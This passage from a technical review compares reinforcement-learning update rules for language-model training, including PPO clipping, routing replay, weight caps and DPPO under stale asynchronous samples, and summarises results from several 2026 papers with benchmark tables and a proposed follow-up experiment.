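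These results conflict less with those of Qi and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In both studies, clipping against recomputed probabilities failed when nothing else limited the difference between the policies. Zheng and colleagues made it work by adding routing replay, which dense models can't use. They also used eight times as many answers per gradient step, which makes each step less noisy. They didn't test clipping against recorded probabilities, so their results don't show which method works better.

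Once training was stable in these runs, making several updates per batch instead of one sped up learning but led to similar peak accuracy.

*PR2* (2026) finds that the routes recorded for routing replay go out of date after a few updates, because the updated model would choose different experts. It proposes predicting the new routes instead.

### Older samples in larger models

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, tested what happens when the delay grows. They trained the same kind of 30-billion-parameter model asynchronously, sending new weights to the sampling software after every update (lag 1) or after every eight (lag 8). All the methods measured change from the recorded probabilities. The scores are the best each run reached on the AIME 2024 problems:

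| Method | Lag 1 | Lag 8 | Later collapse at lag 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.3 | 30.2 | Yes |
| GSPO | 32.3 | 31.5 | Yes |
| GRPO with routing replay (R3) | 31.8 | 29.6 | No |
| GRPO with capped weights | 31.6 | 31.5 | No |
| DPPO | 34.0 | 32.7 | No |
| SAT with GSPO and R3 | 35.8 | 34.8 | No |

SAT, the team's own method, narrows the clip range for tokens whose ratios are in the most extreme tenth of the batch. The differences between scores are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and each score averages eight attempts, so one point is 2.4 correct answers out of 240. The collapses are stronger evidence. Training with plain clipping was stable at lag 1 but collapsed at lag 8 after more than 400 steps, even though it used the recorded probabilities that Qi and colleagues recommend. Adding either routing replay or a cap on the weights prevented the collapse. DPPO avoided collapse without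 either, though one of the paper's authors also helped develop DPPO.

For GRPO, routing replay (R3) roughly halved the final measured mismatch at lag 1 but doubled it at lag 8, as one would expect if recorded routes go stale. But combined with capped weights, R3 still halved the mismatch at lag 8.

Another way to deal with old samples is to mask tokens regardless of the direction of the update. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) keeps PPO's clipping and also drops any token whose squared log ratio is too large relative to the entropy at that position, so the model can change more where many tokens are plausible. PPO lets through a token with a ratio of 900 if its advantage is negative, but this test would normally drop it. The method got the best asynchronous score in 15 of 16 comparisons and closed most of the gap to synchronous GRPO.

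### Rare tokens, learning speed and entropy

The clip-relaxation tests of Qi and colleagues showed that a limit can prevent collapse and still slow learning. For tokens with a probability below 0.1, removing both ends of the clip range worked best, while removing only the lower end reduced entropy.

The upper clipping limit stops a rare token from becoming common quickly, so it tends to lower entropy. The lower limit stops a rare token from disappearing quickly. If the lower limit on the probability ratio is 0.8 per batch, a token needs 18 batches to fall from a probability of 0.05 to 0.001. Without the limit, it could fall that far in one. Removing only the lower limit therefore lets training eliminate alternatives much faster than it can promote new ones. Qi and colleagues nonetheless found that the lower limit was more important for speed, contrary to the reasoning behind DAPO's wider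 upper limit. The tokens affected by clipping also tended to be at high-entropy positions, where several tokens were plausible.

An independent comparison supports part of this. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with eight updates per batch, on mathematics for 400 steps and on programming for 600. They bounded the ratio at 10 for every method, so none was exposed to a weight of 900. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks in each field:

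| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2 | 28.3 |
| GRPO, ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| GRPO, upper limit raised to about 1.25 | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| CISPO | 30.5 | 51.3 |
| DPPO | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| DPPO's rule with twice the threshold | 36.3 | 54.9 |
| Log ratio weighted by recorded probability | 41.5 | 59.7 |

In a paper promoting a different method, DPPO beat ordinary clipping by 11.3 points on mathematics, but slightly raising the upper clip limit gave 6.9 of those points. On programming, DPPO scored a little lower than clipping with the raised limit. Doubling DPPO's threshold changed its scores by 1 to 3 points, so differences of that size are weak evidence of which rule is better.

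The best rule, in the last row, is the team's own. It multiplies the log ratio by the token's recorded probability before applying a limit. A token with a recorded probability of 0.9 can then move to between about 78% and 128% of that probability, which is close to ordinary clipping, while a token at 0.01 has practically no limit. Qi and colleagues had set up nearly the same rule by hand in their relaxation test, and it worked well in both cases.

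Clipping did not cause a collapse in Cai and colleagues' runs, and GRPO more than tripled the model's mathematics score. But the model's entropy fell almost to zero and its score levelled off early, while models trained with the rules that take a token's probability into account kept more variety and went on improving. In Qi and colleagues' large experiments, GRPO with an upper limit of 1.27 had the opposite problem and ended with excessively high entropy. Clipping can evidently leave entropy too low or too high, depending on a small change in its range.

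### Other ways to stay stable

*Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the collapse as an ordinary optimisation problem. In its experiments with Qwen3 base models, mismatch rose sharply at about step 300, just as accuracy fell. Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ reduced the effect of the noisy gradients, but a rate that low slows learning early in training, before the problem appears. The paper therefore proposes lowering the rate during the run. This also limits each update, but it applies to all parameters at once instead of to particular tokens.

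The same paper's results conflict with those of Qi and colleagues on capping the weights. Of the corrections tested in the paper, only a cap on each token's weight prevented collapse, whereas a cap of 3 brought collapse sooner in the tests with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues' results support the cap, and Zheng and colleagues used one throughout. Whether a cap helps probably depends on how large the mismatch is and how low the cap is, but no published experiment varies both.

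Evidence from asynchronous systems also doesn't consistently favour PPO's clipping. *LlamaRL* found in early tests that capping large importance weights worked as well as PPO's clipping or slightly better. *AsyncOPD* (2026) studied distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns from a teacher's probabilities for each token. With stale samples, the decoupled objective brought no consistent gain over importance weighting without clipping. Distillation gives the student guidance at every token, so it may tolerate stale samples better than learning from one score per answer.

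### What is known about learned reward models

Nearly all this evidence comes from rewards that a program can check. The most direct tests with learned reward models are still those of Ahmadian and colleagues, who used only two updates per batch. Qi and colleagues appear to have run the only 2026 comparison of update limits in RLHF. DPPO learned faster than GRPO, but neither collapsed, and GRPO's reward rose from 37 at step 150 to 45 at step 450.

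RLHF may be less fragile because its answers are usually hundreds of tokens long, not tens of thousands. The two programs therefore have fewer places to differ, and an early difference affects less text. Training also starts from a fine-tuned model and usually includes a penalty for drifting from it. These reasons may not hold for newer systems that use learned rewards to train agents on long tasks with stale samples.

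### When clipping is enough

Training with one update per fresh batch doesn't need a limit based on the probability ratio, but it may need a correction for mismatch. With a few updates per batch on a dense model, clipping against the recorded probabilities is a reasonable default. It adds almost no computation and blocks the drops in probability that caused collapse in the 1.5-billion-parameter test. It also slows learning in that setting, but a different clipping range or a limit on how much probability moves can reduce the slowdown.

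Clipping alone probably isn't enough for a mixture-of-experts model trained on samples several updates old. Training also needs a way to reduce the mismatch, such as routing replay, or to reduce the weight of the worst tokens, such as a cap. A divergence mask is a credible alternative. None of these rules guarantees that the whole policy stays within a set distance, because updates on other tokens can still change a masked token's probability.

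The main open case is a learned reward model combined with stale samples. One experiment could settle much of it by training a single model of about 8 billion parameters with five rules:

- no limit
- clipping against recorded probabilities
- clipping against recomputed probabilities
- a limit on the probability moved, measured from recorded probabilities
- the same limit, measured from recomputed probabilities

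Every run would use the same importance weights, cap and reference penalty. Each rule would run with fresh samples and with samples eight updates old, both on ordinary software and on a system without mismatch, such as VeXact. That makes 20 runs per random seed. Human labelers should compare the results at equal distance from the reference model.

If the runs without a limit failed only on ordinary software, fixing the software would be better than refining the limit. If they failed only with old samples, a stricter cap on staleness might be enough. If clipping against recorded probabilities matched the limit on probability moved in every condition, there would be little reason to replace PPO's rule in RLHF. Zheng and colleagues' runs took five to six GPU-hours per gradient step, with a 30-billion-parameter model and answers of up to 32,768 tokens. At that rate, 20 runs of 500 steps would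 take about 55,000 GPU-hours, and a smaller model writing shorter answers would need far less.
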